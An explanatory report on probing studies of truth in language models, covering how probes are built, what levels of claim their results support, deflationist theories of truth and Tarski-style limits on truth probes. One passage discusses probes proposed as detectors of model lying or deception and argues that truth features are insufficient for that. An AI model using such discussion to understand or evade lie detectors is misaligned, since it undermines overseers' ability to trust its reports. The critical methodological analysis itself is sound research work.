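# What probing studies can show about truth in language models

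## What a probe measures and what has been claimed from it

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on the internal numbers of a larger neural network to predict some property of the network's input. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces the method to two 2015 papers that predicted grammatical and semantic properties of words from the vectors representing them. Since 2022, several groups have applied it to truth. They give a language model true and false statements, record the numbers it computes while processing them, and train a probe to tell true statements from false ones using those numbers alone. The probes are often more than 90% accurate on simple factual statements.

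It is less clear what such a result shows. Some researchers conclude only that the true/false labels can be recovered from the model's internals. Others conclude that the model represents truth, has beliefs, or knows when it is lying. The results are hard to interpret partly because researchers often make several of these claims in a single sentence.

### Tokens, layers and activations

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits a text into tokens (words, parts of words, punctuation marks) and turns each token into a vector, which is an ordered list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer a mechanism called attention moves information into a token's vector from the vectors of earlier tokens, and a small feed-forward network then processes each token's vector separately. Both add their results to the vector that is already there.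 *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) gives the rule for token i at layer l, leaving out some technical details, as

h(i, l) = h(i, l−1) + a(i, l) + f(i, l)

where h is the token's vector, a is what attention adds and f is what the feed-forward network adds. This running total is the "residual stream". Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as the channel through which all the layers communicate, and put its width at hundreds of numbers per token in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every possible next token.

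In this report, an activation is the list of numbers a model computes for a token at a given layer. Researchers have to choose which layers and tokens to examine, because even a short sentence produces many activations. For a sentence of ten tokens, a model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation, a typical size in the studies below, computes 320 activations, or about 1.3 million numbers.

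Researchers usually probe the activation at the last token because the model processes each token without access to later ones. In "The city of Paris is in France.", the activation for "Paris" cannot draw on "France", while the activation at the full stop can draw on the whole sentence. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, reason that if the model computes and stores a judgement about the statement, the last token's activation will capture it. They tried both the full stop and the word before it and found little difference. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, found that the main differences between activations at the last word sometimes reflected the word itself, so that statements ending in "China" clustered together whether they were true or false. They based their choice of token on a different test, in which they swapped activations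 between a true and a false prompt, one token and layer at a time. Swaps at the statement's last word and at the full stop both shifted the model's answer, and they chose the full stop because it comes later. When a prompt asks the model to answer "True" or "False", as in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025), researchers use the token just before the answer.

There is no comparable argument for choosing a particular layer. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, note that earlier studies of truth directions typically used a single layer. Marks and Tegmark chose theirs with the swapping test, and others took the layer where true and false statements differ most relative to the variation within each group. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) reports that accuracy peaks in the middle layers in every model and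 dataset it covers. Poulis and colleagues probed every layer and found that the depth at which true and false statements can be separated depends on the task. Statements of single facts can be separated in early to middle layers, but sums only much later.

### How a probe is made

A team starts with a list of statements, each labelled true or false. It runs every statement through the model and saves the activation at the chosen token and layer. The model's parameters stay fixed throughout, and the probe receives only the numbers in the activation, not the text. The team then sets some statements aside, commonly a fifth, fits the probe to the rest, and measures how often the probe labels the held-out statements correctly. The held-out test is essential because a linear probe has one adjustable weight for each number in the activation, and with 4,096 weights it can fit almost any labelling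 of 800 statements, including a random one.

The most common probe is logistic regression. It multiplies each number in the activation h by a weight, adds up the products (written w · h), adds a constant b, and squeezes the total into a probability:

p(true) = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The probability is 0.5 when the total is zero, near 1 when the total is large and positive, and near 0 when it is large and negative. Fitting means adjusting w and b step by step until the probabilities are as close as possible to the labels. Poulis and colleagues subtract the average activation first, which lets them drop b.

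The activation enters this formula only through w · h, so the probe uses only the activation's position along a single line. Researchers call the direction of such a line a "truth direction" when true and false statements separate along it, and *Truth is Universal* (2024) defines the term this way. A truth direction is one kind of truth-like feature, meaning any pattern in the activations that separates true from false statements in some dataset, whatever the pattern represents.

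Marks and Tegmark propose a direction that needs no fitting at all. They average the activations of the true statements (μ⁺), average those of the false statements (μ⁻), and subtract:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻, with p(true) = σ(θ · h)

Here too, h is the activation after subtracting the overall average. For a simple example, suppose activations have two numbers instead of thousands, and that two true statements have the activations (4, 1) and (2, 3) and two false ones have (1, 0) and (−1, 2). The true statements average (3, 2) and the false ones (0, 1), so θ is the difference, (3, 1). The overall average is (1.5, 1.5). Subtracting it from the first true statement's activation leaves (2.5, −0.5), which gives a score of 3 × 2.5 + 1 × (−0.5) = 7. The other true statement scores 3, and the false ones score −3 and −7. The corresponding probabilities are 0.999, 0.95, 0.05 and 0.001, so the probe labels all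 four statements correctly.

A logistic probe fitted to the same four points points along (1, 1) instead, if the fitting runs long enough. The two statements within each group differ by (−2, 2), which reflects something unrelated to truth, perhaps the continent, and (1, 1) is perpendicular to that difference. Marks and Tegmark had this situation in mind. When a line can separate the groups, logistic regression finds the direction with the widest gap between them, so it tilts away from any other feature that overlaps with truth. This works well for sorting statements of the same kind, but the model's activations may shift with truth along a different direction. The two probes can also disagree on new statements. A false statement at (3, −1) scores 2 on the difference-in-means probe, which classifies it as true, while the direction (1, 1) puts it on the false side. The direction a study reports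 therefore depends partly on the method. The difference in accuracy need not be large. *How Context Shapes Truth* found logistic regression among the most accurate methods, difference-in-means probes reasonably good, and a small neural network weaker than logistic regression.

The fifth statement also shows why papers report two scores. The difference-in-means probe classifies four of the five statements correctly, so its accuracy is 80%. The other common score, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores above a randomly chosen false one. Both true statements (7 and 3) score above all three false ones (2, −3 and −7), so the AUROC is 1. The probe's one error comes from where the cut-off is placed. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an AUROC of 0 means the probe separates true from false perfectly but with the sign reversed. Poulis and colleagues found AUROCs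 close to 0 in some early layers when they trained probes on plain statements and tested them on negated ones.

### The first supervised study

Supervised probing for truth began with Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*. They argued that a model that predicts text well should have some internal notion of whether a sentence is true, because a sentence's truth affects what is likely to follow it. For example, a text that has just said the sun orbits the Earth is likely to go on to call this an old misconception, whereas a text that has said the Earth orbits the sun is more likely to move on to the other planets.

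Azaria and Mitchell assembled 6,084 statements on six topics: cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and general scientific facts. For the first five, they used tables of facts, writing a true statement from one row ("The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1") and a false one by substituting the value from another row ("The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34"). They used ChatGPT to generate the scientific facts and their opposites, which two people then checked. The probe was a neural network with three hidden layers, so it was not limited to a single direction. They trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth, for each topic in turn, to see whether it had learned something more general than the vocabulary of one subject.

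Probes trained on activations from the middle layer of LLaMA2-7b, a Meta model, had an average accuracy of 83%, ranging from 92% on statements about cities to 69% on statements about chemical elements. For OPT-6.7b, an older Meta model, accuracy was 71% at the best layer. When asked whether the statements were true, after seeing a few labelled examples, OPT-6.7b answered correctly about 54% of the time.

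They also tested 245 sentences that OPT-6.7b had generated. The best layer reached an accuracy of only 64% but an AUROC of 0.76, the same pattern as in the five-point example. The probes called about 70% of the sentences true, and when the researchers used some of the sentences to set a stricter cut-off, accuracy on the others rose to 71%. The results are respectable for a first attempt, but Levinstein and Herrmann soon showed that probes of this design fail on negated statements.

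Some of the paper's claims are stronger than its results. The abstract claims that a model's internal state "can be used to reveal the truthfulness of statements", which the experiments support for these six topics. The introduction describes the held-out topics as a way "to extract the LLM's internal belief". The list of contributions puts "know" in quotation marks, but the title drops the quotation marks and adds a claim about lying.

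### Five claims

It is possible to separate what such sentences assert into five claims, each committing its author to more than the last.

The weakest claim is a *decoding claim*, that this kind of probe can predict this dataset's labels from the model's activations. It applies only to a particular combination of probe, model, layer and dataset. Belinkov's formal definition likewise treats a probe's score as depending on the probe and its data as well as on the model. A good result on held-out statements is enough to support a decoding claim.

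A *tracking claim* is the claim that the feature varies with truth over a stated range of statements and contexts, including cases where rival properties differ from truth. A rival property agrees with truth on most of the statements tested. The standard example is being widely believed. Almost everyone believes that Paris is in France, so a probe that detects popular belief would score just as well on that statement as one that detects truth. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) adds "reasonableness" and being widely believed by experts to the rival properties that could fit the same labels.

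A *use claim* is the claim that the model's outputs depend on the feature as one would expect if the feature marked truth. No probe score can establish this, because the score would be the same if every later layer ignored the feature. Belinkov calls this disconnect between probe and model a main limitation of the method. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) goes further and recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses about what matters causally, then testing those hypotheses in other ways, such as changing the activations and observing the output.

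Under a *representation claim*, the feature has content, so it can be wrong about a statement. Suppose a probe gives a high score to "Tiztoutine is in Niger", when the town is in Morocco. Someone who makes only a decoding claim will count this as the probe's error, but someone who makes a representation claim can say that the probe worked and the model was wrong, because the model had marked a false statement as true. Justifying that description requires some account of why the feature stands for truth and not for something that correlates with it.

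The last claim is the *belief claim*, that the representation plays the role in the model that belief plays in an agent. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, require accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use before they call a representation belief-like. A single probe score is direct evidence only of accuracy.

Marks and Tegmark derived a direction from likely and unlikely text. It sorted true statements from false ones poorly, but adding it to a model's activations or subtracting it from them could still push the model's answers towards "TRUE" or "FALSE".

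### What published phrases assert

"The model represents truth" is the most common of the mixed phrases. Marks and Tegmark write that large enough models "linearly represent the truth or falsehood of factual statements". They base this on visualisations, tests on other datasets and interventions, so "represent" covers evidence about decoding, tracking and use, while also suggesting a claim about content. They are more careful in their limitations, where they acknowledge that with simple, uncontroversial statements they could not distinguish truth from "commonly believed" or "verifiable". Poulis and colleagues ask whether models "encode representations of truth" and take the answer to be yes if some direction separates correct from incorrect statements. Used this way, a representation claim is just a decoding claim. The definition is legitimate, but a reader who has not seen it will infer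 more than the experiment showed.

Recent work still sometimes describes decoding results as findings about what models represent. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) summarises earlier work as showing that models "internally represent factual status" even when they generate the wrong answer. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) makes only a decoding claim, that the truth value of a statement is "linearly readable from the residual stream".

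"The model knows it is lying" is a stronger claim still, because it implies that the model asserted something and believed the opposite. Yet the researchers, with some help from ChatGPT, supplied all 6,084 statements in Azaria and Mitchell's main dataset. The model only processed them, so it made no assertion that could be a lie. Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) likewise claim in *Caught in the Act* that linear probes "can detect deception" in a model's responses. A feature that separates true from false statements would not be enough to detect deception. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes a hypothetical feature that responds to truth and falsehood whether or not the model produced the statement. Such a feature would react to a user's honest mistake as readily as to a lie.

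Later papers tend to omit the caution with which specialists may read these phrases, and which Azaria and Mitchell's quotation marks may have been meant to signal. The 2024 review *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* takes the gap between the probe's 71% and the lower score from prompting to suggest "latent information about falsity" that the model does not fully exploit when it generates text. The comparison cannot support this conclusion about how the model uses information. The probe had learned from thousands of labelled statements and the prompt contained at most five, which might explain much of the gap.

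### An invented study

Suppose a team collects 1,000 statements such as "The city of Paris is in France.", half of them true and half false. It runs them through a language model and records a middle layer's activation at each full stop. It then fits a logistic probe to the activations from 800 statements and tests it on the other 200. The probe labels 192 correctly, an accuracy of 96%, while guessing would get about 100 right. With 200 test statements, sampling error gives a range of roughly 92% to 98%. So far the result supports the decoding claim that a logistic probe can read the true/false labels of these city statements from this model's activations with about 96% accuracy.

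## Saying what "true" means, and what the minimal reading allows

The team in the invented study sorted its 1,000 statements into true and false without defining "true", and it didn't need a definition for a statement like "The city of Paris is in France." The question of what "true" means is harder to avoid when someone writes that a model "tracks truth" or "represents truth", because the noun makes truth sound like a thing with its own nature that the model has somehow picked up. Some philosophers use the word without implying this, and their usage is enough for most of the claims researchers want to make from probing studies.

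### The equivalence schema

The minimal reading, or deflationism, holds that truth has no underlying nature to discover. It starts from a pattern that philosophers call the equivalence schema:

the statement that p is true if and only if p

Replacing both occurrences of p with the same sentence gives an instance, such as "the statement that Paris is in France is true if and only if Paris is in France". Hardly anyone disputes such instances. Deflationists add that the instances are all, or nearly all, there is to say about truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deflationism About Truth* (1997, last revised in June 2026) sets out the main versions of deflationism and the objections to them.

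Frank Ramsey argued in 1927 that the word "true" adds no content. Someone who says it is true that Caesar was murdered is saying only that Caesar was murdered. In 1970, W.V.O. Quine applied the word to sentences. Quotation marks around "snow is white" name the sentence, and adding "is true" cancels them, so the speaker is talking about snow again. In 1990, Paul Horwich proposed a theory of truth whose axioms are the instances of the schema, an endless list with no deeper principle behind it. Hartry Field argued in 1994 that calling a sentence true adds nothing to what the speaker already understands by it.

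Even if the word "true" adds so little, it lets people generalise over statements without listing them. Quine, Horwich and Field all take this to be its main use. Ramsey noticed that "He is always right" is harder to paraphrase, because the remark does not contain the statements it is about. Someone who trusts Smith completely can say "Everything Smith says is true" instead of saying "if Smith says that birds are dinosaurs, then birds are dinosaurs" and then the same for everything else Smith might say.

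Whether "true" applies to sentences or to what they express matters when labelling a dataset. "The city of Tripoli is in Lebanon." is true of the Lebanese port and false of the Libyan capital, so its label depends on which city is meant. Jackson, Oppy and Smith similarly argued against deflationists in 1994 that whether the sentence "snow is white" is true depends on what the sentence means as well as on snow. Field answers by applying the schema only to sentences that already have a meaning. In a probing study, the team supplies the meaning, so the labels record whether the statements are true as the team reads them. They don't show how, or whether, the model understands the statements.

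### What other theories add

A substantive theory of truth accepts the schema and tries to explain why its instances hold. On the correspondence theory, a statement is true if it corresponds to a fact. Arai and Tsugawa (2024) trace this idea to Aristotle in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* On the coherence theory, a statement is true if it fits with a suitable set of beliefs. Pluralists hold that truth consists in different things in different subjects, perhaps correspondence for statements about cities and provability for arithmetic.

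For the city statements, the choice between deflationism and correspondence does not change any labels. A coherence theory might change some, depending on whose beliefs it uses. If it used the beliefs that most people share, truth would come close to being widespread belief, and a careful study would no longer have to rule out widespread belief as a rival property. The "consensus theory of truth" that Arai and Tsugawa propose for language models raises the same difficulty. The equivalence schema is enough to distinguish truth from widespread belief, because under it "Tiztoutine is in Niger" is true if and only if Tiztoutine is in Niger, regardless of how many people think so.

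Critics say that deflationism cannot explain how truth depends on the world. It seems right that the statement that snow is white is true because snow is white. But if "the statement that snow is white is true" and "snow is white" are equivalent, swapping one for the other yields "snow is white because snow is white", which explains nothing. Deflationists usually reply that "because" does not permit such swaps, even between statements that cannot differ in truth value. This view of "because" is widely held apart from deflationism, so deflationists are not inventing it to save their theory. Horwich accepts that a true statement is true because something in the world is a certain way, and denies only that this requires a theory of correspondence.

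### Scepticism about machine minds

In writing about AI, "deflationism" often means something else. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) use it for the view that it is always a mistake to attribute mental states to language models. They argue against that view and defend a modest alternative, that people may sometimes attribute undemanding states such as beliefs to a model but should be more cautious about consciousness.

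The two positions are independent. A person can think that truth has no nature and that language models have beliefs, or that truth is correspondence to facts and that language models have no beliefs. People may confuse the two positions partly because Robert Brandom, a deflationist about truth, also explains meaning through the inferences that speakers make, without starting from a relation between words and the world. Arai and Tsugawa argue that his account of meaning suits language models, but their claim is about how models process language and does not follow from the equivalence schema.

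*Language Without Propositions* (2026) argues that current models make things up because they have no internal representation of propositions, the things that are true or false. If this is right, it undermines the representation claim. It doesn't undermine the decoding claim, because the probing team applies "true" to sentences that the team itself understands. A feature could vary with truth in a system that has no concept of truth, just as the height of the mercury in a thermometer varies with temperature.

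### Three statements without the word "true"

Suppose the team writes "The score is high exactly when the statement is true", counting any score above 0.5 as high. If the team can name the statement, it can use the equivalence schema to remove the word "true". For example, it can replace "'The city of Paris is in France' is true" with "the city of Paris is in France", which leaves a claim about a score and a city. The table does this for three statements, with invented scores.

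| Statement | The claim without "true" | Score | Location | Does the claim hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The city of Paris is in France. | The score is high if and only if the city of Paris is in France. | 0.98 | France | Yes |
| The city of Lagos is in Peru. | The score is high if and only if the city of Lagos is in Peru. | 0.03 | Nigeria | Yes |
| The city of Tiztoutine is in Niger. | The score is high if and only if the city of Tiztoutine is in Niger. | 0.81 | Morocco | No |

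Checking these claims requires a probe and an atlas. The team can restate its main result in the same way, since an accuracy of 96% means that 192 of 200 such claims hold. The decoding claim therefore doesn't commit the team to any theory of truth, and rejecting the correspondence theory, or any other, gives a critic no reason to object to it.

The minimal reading also allows us to say, as a representation claim does, that a feature is mistaken about Tiztoutine. The mistake is only that the feature marks the statement as true when Tiztoutine is not in Niger.

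Even the schema is enough to distinguish truth from good evidential support. Crispin Wright pointed out in 1992 that the two behave differently under negation. Someone who has never heard of Tiztoutine has no good grounds for saying that it is in Niger or for saying that it is not. Yet if it is not true that Tiztoutine is in Niger, then Tiztoutine is not in Niger, and by the schema the negated statement is true. So a feature that marked good support would be low for both an unfamiliar statement and its negation, while a feature that marked truth would be high for one of them. Wright concluded that truth is a standard for assertion in addition to good evidence, and that deflationists cannot accommodate this. Field agreed that truth is an additional standard but held that deflationists can accommodate it. On his account, wanting to assert only what is true is wanting to say that snow is white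 only if it is white, that Lagos is in Peru only if it is in Peru, and so on, and the word "true" lets us express all of these conditions at once.

Some statements seem to be neither true nor false. "The city of El Dorado is in Colombia" may be an example, since there is no such city. On the minimal reading, calling it neither true nor false leads to a contradiction. If the statement is not true, then by the schema El Dorado is not in Colombia. If it is not false either, then by the matching schema for "false" it is not the case that El Dorado is not in Colombia. Some deflationists respond by changing the logic, and others say that such a sentence expresses nothing for the schema to apply to. Researchers who use only the labels "true" and "false" can leave these statements out and report that they did.

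### Statements that nobody has listed

The team will usually want to say something about statements outside its list of 1,000. If they all have the form "The city of X is in Y.", the team still does not need the word "true". It can write that for any city and any country, the score for the sentence placing that city in that country is high if and only if the city is in the country. This is an ordinary generalisation about cities and countries, and it covers every unlisted statement of this form.

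This stops working when the range includes statements of different kinds. A team that adds "The atomic number of hydrogen is 1." and "Whales are mammals." has no cities and countries to generalise over, and what varies from case to case is now a whole sentence. It would like to write:

for every p, the score for the statement that p is high if and only if p

English has no natural way to say this, because words such as "it" and "everything" stand in for names of things, while the last p stands in for a whole sentence. "True" solves the problem by letting us refer to the sentence by name. The team can write "for every statement in the range, its score is high if and only if it is true", and readers can use the schema to turn each instance back into a claim about cities, hydrogen or whales. Quine made the same point more generally, saying that the word is invaluable for generalisations that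 no ordinary noun can cover.

So we need the word "true" to state a tracking claim that covers several subjects, but not to state a decoding claim about listed statements. The need is purely logical, because the general claim only extends to each statement what the table states for three, without adding that the statements have anything else in common.

This account of generalising has a well-known difficulty. Alfred Tarski showed that accepting every instance of the schema is not enough to prove general laws such as "every statement of the form 'if p, then p' is true", because a proof can use only finitely many instances and the law covers infinitely many. Anil Gupta and others have used this against Horwich, whose theory consists of the instances. The problem is serious for a theory meant to explain why people accept the laws of logic. It matters much less for a probing study, because a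 team needs "true" to state its generalisation and supports that generalisation by testing a sample of statements.

### Whether there is anything for a feature to detect

One objection is that probing for truth makes no sense under deflationism, because if truth has no nature, true statements have nothing in common for a probe to detect.

Part of this is right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares "Caracas is the capital of Venezuela" with "The earth revolves around the sun". Venezuela's political history explains the first, the physics of the solar system explains the second, and no common explanation covers both. Mammals are different, because common descent helps explain why each of them is a mammal. On this view, truth is more like being a game, since chess and catch are both games but no underlying feature explains why each counts as one.

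The conclusion does not follow, because people can sort games from other things even if games share no nature. Many deflationists, Horwich among them, accept that truth is a property in the thin sense that there is a fact about which statements have it and which do not. A probe needs nothing more to be right or wrong about each statement. Quine and Brandom go further and deny that "is true" names a property at all, but even they can accept every row of the table. For them, "the probe detects truth" is at most a convenient summary of the rows.

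On a deflationary view, truth has no nature that could explain why a single direction would separate true from false statements in many subjects, so the explanation must lie in the model and the text it learned from. Azaria and Mitchell's argument suggests one. Whatever the subject, text that follows a falsehood is more likely to contain a correction. A model that marked falsehoods the same way in every subject could use one mechanism to predict all the corrections. A deflationist can therefore accept a single truth direction. But writers correct what they take to be false, so a direction that arose this way might follow common opinion wherever opinion and truth differ.

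Finding one truth direction or several is evidence about the model, but hardly any evidence about what truth is. A correspondence theorist believes that all true statements stand in the same relation to the facts, so there is a common property that a single direction could represent. The model may not have such a direction, though, because it learned from text and may have found other ways to predict it. Failing to find one would not refute the theory either. Whales and mice are both mammals, but a model might represent them so differently that no single direction picks out both. For the same reason, separate directions for separate subjects would be consistent with pluralism about truth but would not prove it.

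### Whether truth explains success

The best-known argument for a more substantial notion of truth is that the truth of people's beliefs helps explain their success. If Mary wants to get to a party and believes that it is at 1001 Northside Avenue, she will probably get there if her belief is true. If the party is at 1001 Southside Avenue, she probably will not. Hilary Putnam argued in 1978 that people tend to reach their goals if their beliefs about how to reach them are true. He added that many of these beliefs are true, which explains why people tend to reach certain kinds of goals. This makes truth part of a causal explanation, a strange role for a mere device of generalisation. Field came to favour deflationism, but he called the role of truth conditions in explaining behaviour and its success the most serious worry about the view.

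Deflationists reply that each success has its own explanation, which doesn't mention truth. Mary got to the party because she believed that it was at 1001 Northside Avenue and it was at 1001 Northside Avenue. If she had believed that it was at 17 Elm Street, and it had been there, that would have explained her success instead. Putnam's generalisation combines infinitely many explanations of this kind, and the word "true" lets us state them all at once.

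The reply works well for Mary, but critics have asked whether it also works for the generalisation. Nic Damnjanovic points out that if metal objects conduct electricity, people naturally conclude that being metal helps explain why a thing conducts. If people with true beliefs tend to get what they want, it seems arbitrary not to conclude that the truth of their beliefs helps explain their success. Stephen Leeds answers that the two generalisations are of different kinds, because the one about truth bundles together many unrelated causal connections by means of the word "true". Another answer is to grant that truth explains things in some sense but deny that this makes it substantive, since on some accounts of explanation even a thin property can explain.

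Philip Kitcher's 2002 objection is harder to meet because it concerns patterns of success. Suppose a walker with a good map finds the station, then the museum, then the hotel. The deflationist can explain each arrival separately, but these explanations seem to leave out the obvious one, that the map is accurate. Will Gamester has added that a deflationist who gives only these explanations cannot distinguish the walker from someone who reaches the same places by lucky guesses, since each belief was correct in both cases. Chase Wrenn agrees with Kitcher that deflationists must explain systematic success, but argues that they are better placed to do so than their opponents.

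Wrenn's side seems to have the stronger argument, at least for maps. The walker differs from the lucky guesser because someone surveyed the streets, so if the station had been elsewhere, the map would have shown it there. That explains how the map came to match the town, and "accurate" or "true" can summarise the match without being a further cause. The dispute continues, and probing studies will not settle it.

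The success argument has also been made for language models. Herrmann and Levinstein argue that tracking truth is useful in many contexts, so it should be "a live hypothesis" that language models represent whether some sentences are true. A deflationist can accept this as a series of particular claims. Registering whether Paris is in France helps a model predict travel writing, registering whether hydrogen has atomic number 1 helps it predict chemistry textbooks, and so on. Read this way, the argument gives a reason to look for truth-like features but does not show that truth itself plays a causal role. Kitcher's point applies here too. If a feature helped a model give correct answers on many subjects, a list of those answers would not explain why it was reliable. An account of how training produced the feature might, much as the surveyors' work explains the map's accuracy.

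The representation claim is harder to combine with the minimal reading. Many philosophers and linguists explain the meaning of a sentence by the conditions under which it would be true. Michael Dummett objected in 1959 that instances of the schema cannot explain both what sentences mean and what "true" means. Horwich compares this to having one equation and two unknowns. Some deflationists explain meaning without using truth, and others argue that the circularity is harmless. The problem does not arise for the decoding and tracking claims, which presuppose what the statements mean. But a researcher who says that a feature has content because of its truth conditions has to say whether a minimal notion of truth is enough for that explanation.

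### Tarski's theorem and a sentence about the probe

The equivalence schema has a limit that applies to everyone who uses it. Consider the sentence "This sentence is not true." By the schema, it is true if and only if it is not true. Tarski turned this old paradox, the liar, into a theorem. *Diminishing Returns in Expanding Generative Models and Godel-Tarski-Lob Limits* (2026) states it for arithmetic: there is no arithmetical formula True(x) such that, for every arithmetical sentence φ,

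ℕ ⊨ True(⌜φ⌝) if and only if ℕ ⊨ φ

Here ⌜φ⌝ is a number that serves as a code for φ, and "ℕ ⊨" means that what follows holds of the whole numbers.

The proof relies on giving sentences number codes, so that a formula about numbers can also describe sentences. For any such formula, a construction due to Kurt Gödel gives a sentence that holds exactly when the formula applies to the sentence's own code. Applying this construction to "not True(x)" produces a sentence L that holds if and only if True(⌜L⌝) does not. But if True(x) worked as intended, L would hold if and only if True(⌜L⌝) did. These two conditions contradict each other, so no formula True(x) can work as intended.

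As *The Measurement Problem Is the "Measurement" Problem* (2018) explains, Tarski avoided the contradiction by defining truth only for languages that do not refer to their own sentences, and placing the word "true" in a richer language used to talk about them. Weaver (2025), in *Truth and meaningfulness*, prefers to keep a single language and apply the schema only to meaningful sentences. He notes that a function that labels every meaningful sentence t or f still fails, because a sentence saying that the function labels it f would be meaningful, and either label leads to a contradiction. He concludes that reasoning about truth requires intuitionistic logic, which does not assume that every statement is either true or false, but this conclusion is more controversial than the theorem.

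Jansma, in *Truth is not a direction* (2026), applies the construction to probes. His target sentence is "The truth probe's score for this sentence evaluates to FALSE." If the probe outputs TRUE, the sentence is false, because it misdescribes the score. If the probe outputs FALSE, the sentence is true, so the probe is wrong either way. Jansma concludes that no definable probe can capture truth exactly for a language rich enough to describe that probe, and English is rich enough.

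Jansma calls the result a paradox, but it is milder than the liar paradox. Anyone can look up a probe's output, so once the probe has run, the sentence is plainly true or false, and the probe is wrong about it. A contradiction arises only if we assume that the probe is never wrong.

Allowing scores between 0 and 1 gives some paradoxical sentences a consistent score, but not all of them. If the score x of "This sentence is not true" is its degree of truth, then x should equal 1 − x, so x is 1/2. But "This sentence has a truth score less than 0.5" has no consistent score. Any score below 0.5 would make it completely true, so its score should be 1, and any score of 0.5 or more would make it completely false, so its score should be 0. In any case, a logistic probe's output estimates how likely the label "true" is, not how true the sentence is.

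Jansma also tested the idea by training a probe on 120 labelled sentences, using activations from the Qwen3.5-4B model, and trying it on 36 others. It labelled 94% of them correctly, with an AUROC of 0.98. With a test this small, sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 82% to 98% for the accuracy. The only mistakes were on sentences about arithmetic, such as "five times seven is thirty-five". The results on sentences about the probe's own score were, in his words, "all over the place". The probe correctly scored "This sentence is written in English", so self-reference alone was not the problem.

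He describes the test as a toy example that shows only that the attack can be carried out. The argument does not depend on the test, because a steady, confident score would have been just as wrong as an erratic one. A simpler explanation for the erratic scores is that Qwen3.5-4B had no information about a probe that Jansma built after the model was trained, so it had little basis for judging any claim about the probe's scores, even one that is not paradoxical.

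The limit is only that every probe is wrong about some sentences that describe its own output. It doesn't determine how many mistakes a probe makes elsewhere, so a probe could be right about every city and still fail on Jansma's sentence. Despite the paper's title, the limit is not specific to directions. Jansma notes that a non-linear classifier faces the same problem, as would a group of people who had to mark every English sentence as true or false. He still expects truth probes to be useful, and compares them to mathematics, which Tarski's theorem has not seriously held back.

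The city study avoids the problem for the reason Tarski gave. Its statements are about cities and countries, and none mentions a sentence, a score or a probe. The team uses "true" only in its own account of those statements. No probe could detect truth in every English sentence, and a paper can avoid claiming that its probe does by stating which kinds of sentences the claim covers.

After this step, the strongest claim the team could make is that a logistic probe can use this model's activations to classify city statements of this form as true or false with about 96% accuracy. In this claim, to call a statement true is only to say that the city is in the country named.

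## Choosing statements and labels that separate truth from similar properties

A fitted probe can use any pattern in the activations that matches the labels. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that a supervised probe therefore learns to predict the labels, which amounts to predicting truth only if the labels are right. They found imperfect examples even in Azaria and Mitchell's careful dataset, such as the claim that humans have five senses. If that claim is labeled "true", a probe that detects textbook claims fits the label better than one that detects true claims.

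Even when the labels are correct, a probe may detect a property that accompanies truth rather than truth itself. Researchers need statements that they can label with certainty and that the model has probably learned something about. This excludes claims such as "France is hexagonal", or that a higher minimum wage will raise unemployment. The remaining statements are settled facts, which most people accept, textbooks print and anyone can check online. Levinstein and Herrmann list eleven properties that a probe could track on such data and still score well, including "true and commonly believed", "true and easily verified online" and "true or asserted in textbooks".

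They compare this to a classifier trained to tell cows from camels using photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand, which may learn to detect grass instead. Adding photographs of cows on a beach can fix that. True statements that nobody accepts and no book contains are harder to find, because the researcher also needs some way of knowing that they are true.

### Statements on which truth and common belief disagree

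Suppose a survey shows that common opinion matches the atlas on 960 of the team's 1,000 statements. A probe that followed common belief perfectly would then score 96%, the same as the team's probe. It would be wrong on the 40 statements that most people get wrong, so a first check is whether the team's probe also fails on those statements. This check gives only weak evidence, because a model that learned from people's writing may share some of their mistakes.

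The team could test this better with new statements. Suppose it finds 100 cities that most people place in the wrong country and writes one true and one false statement about each. If most people think Bratislava is in Slovenia, they will reject the true statement "The city of Bratislava is in Slovakia." and accept the false statement "The city of Bratislava is in Slovenia." Truth and common belief then disagree on all 200 statements. The table shows how many statements a probe would label correctly if it followed each property perfectly, assuming that half of the 40 disagreements in the original set are true statements and half are false.

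| Property the probe follows | Original 1,000 | 100 true statements most people reject | 100 false statements most people accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Common belief | 960 | 0 | 0 |
| True and commonly believed | 980 | 0 | 100 |
| True or commonly believed | 980 | 100 | 0 |

The team should report the two new groups separately. A probe that followed "true and commonly believed" would get 100 of the 200 new statements right, all in one group. A probe that guessed would get about the same total, but with about 50 right in each group. Pooling the old and new statements would be even worse, because a probe that followed common belief would score 960 out of 1,200, or 80%, which would seem good.

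The team also has to leave the new statements out of the fitting, because it wants to know which property the existing probe tracks. Fitting a second probe on data that includes some of them would instead test whether the activations contain any direction that separates truth from common belief.

Suppose the existing probe correctly labels 93 of the true statements and 91 of the false ones. Its overall accuracy of 92%, with a sampling range of roughly 87% to 95%, would be strong evidence against all three rivals in the table. A low score would be harder to interpret, because the probe's labels might track common belief, or the feature might mark truth in a model that has learned the popular mistake. The team could reduce this ambiguity by first asking the model where each city is and using only the cities it places correctly.

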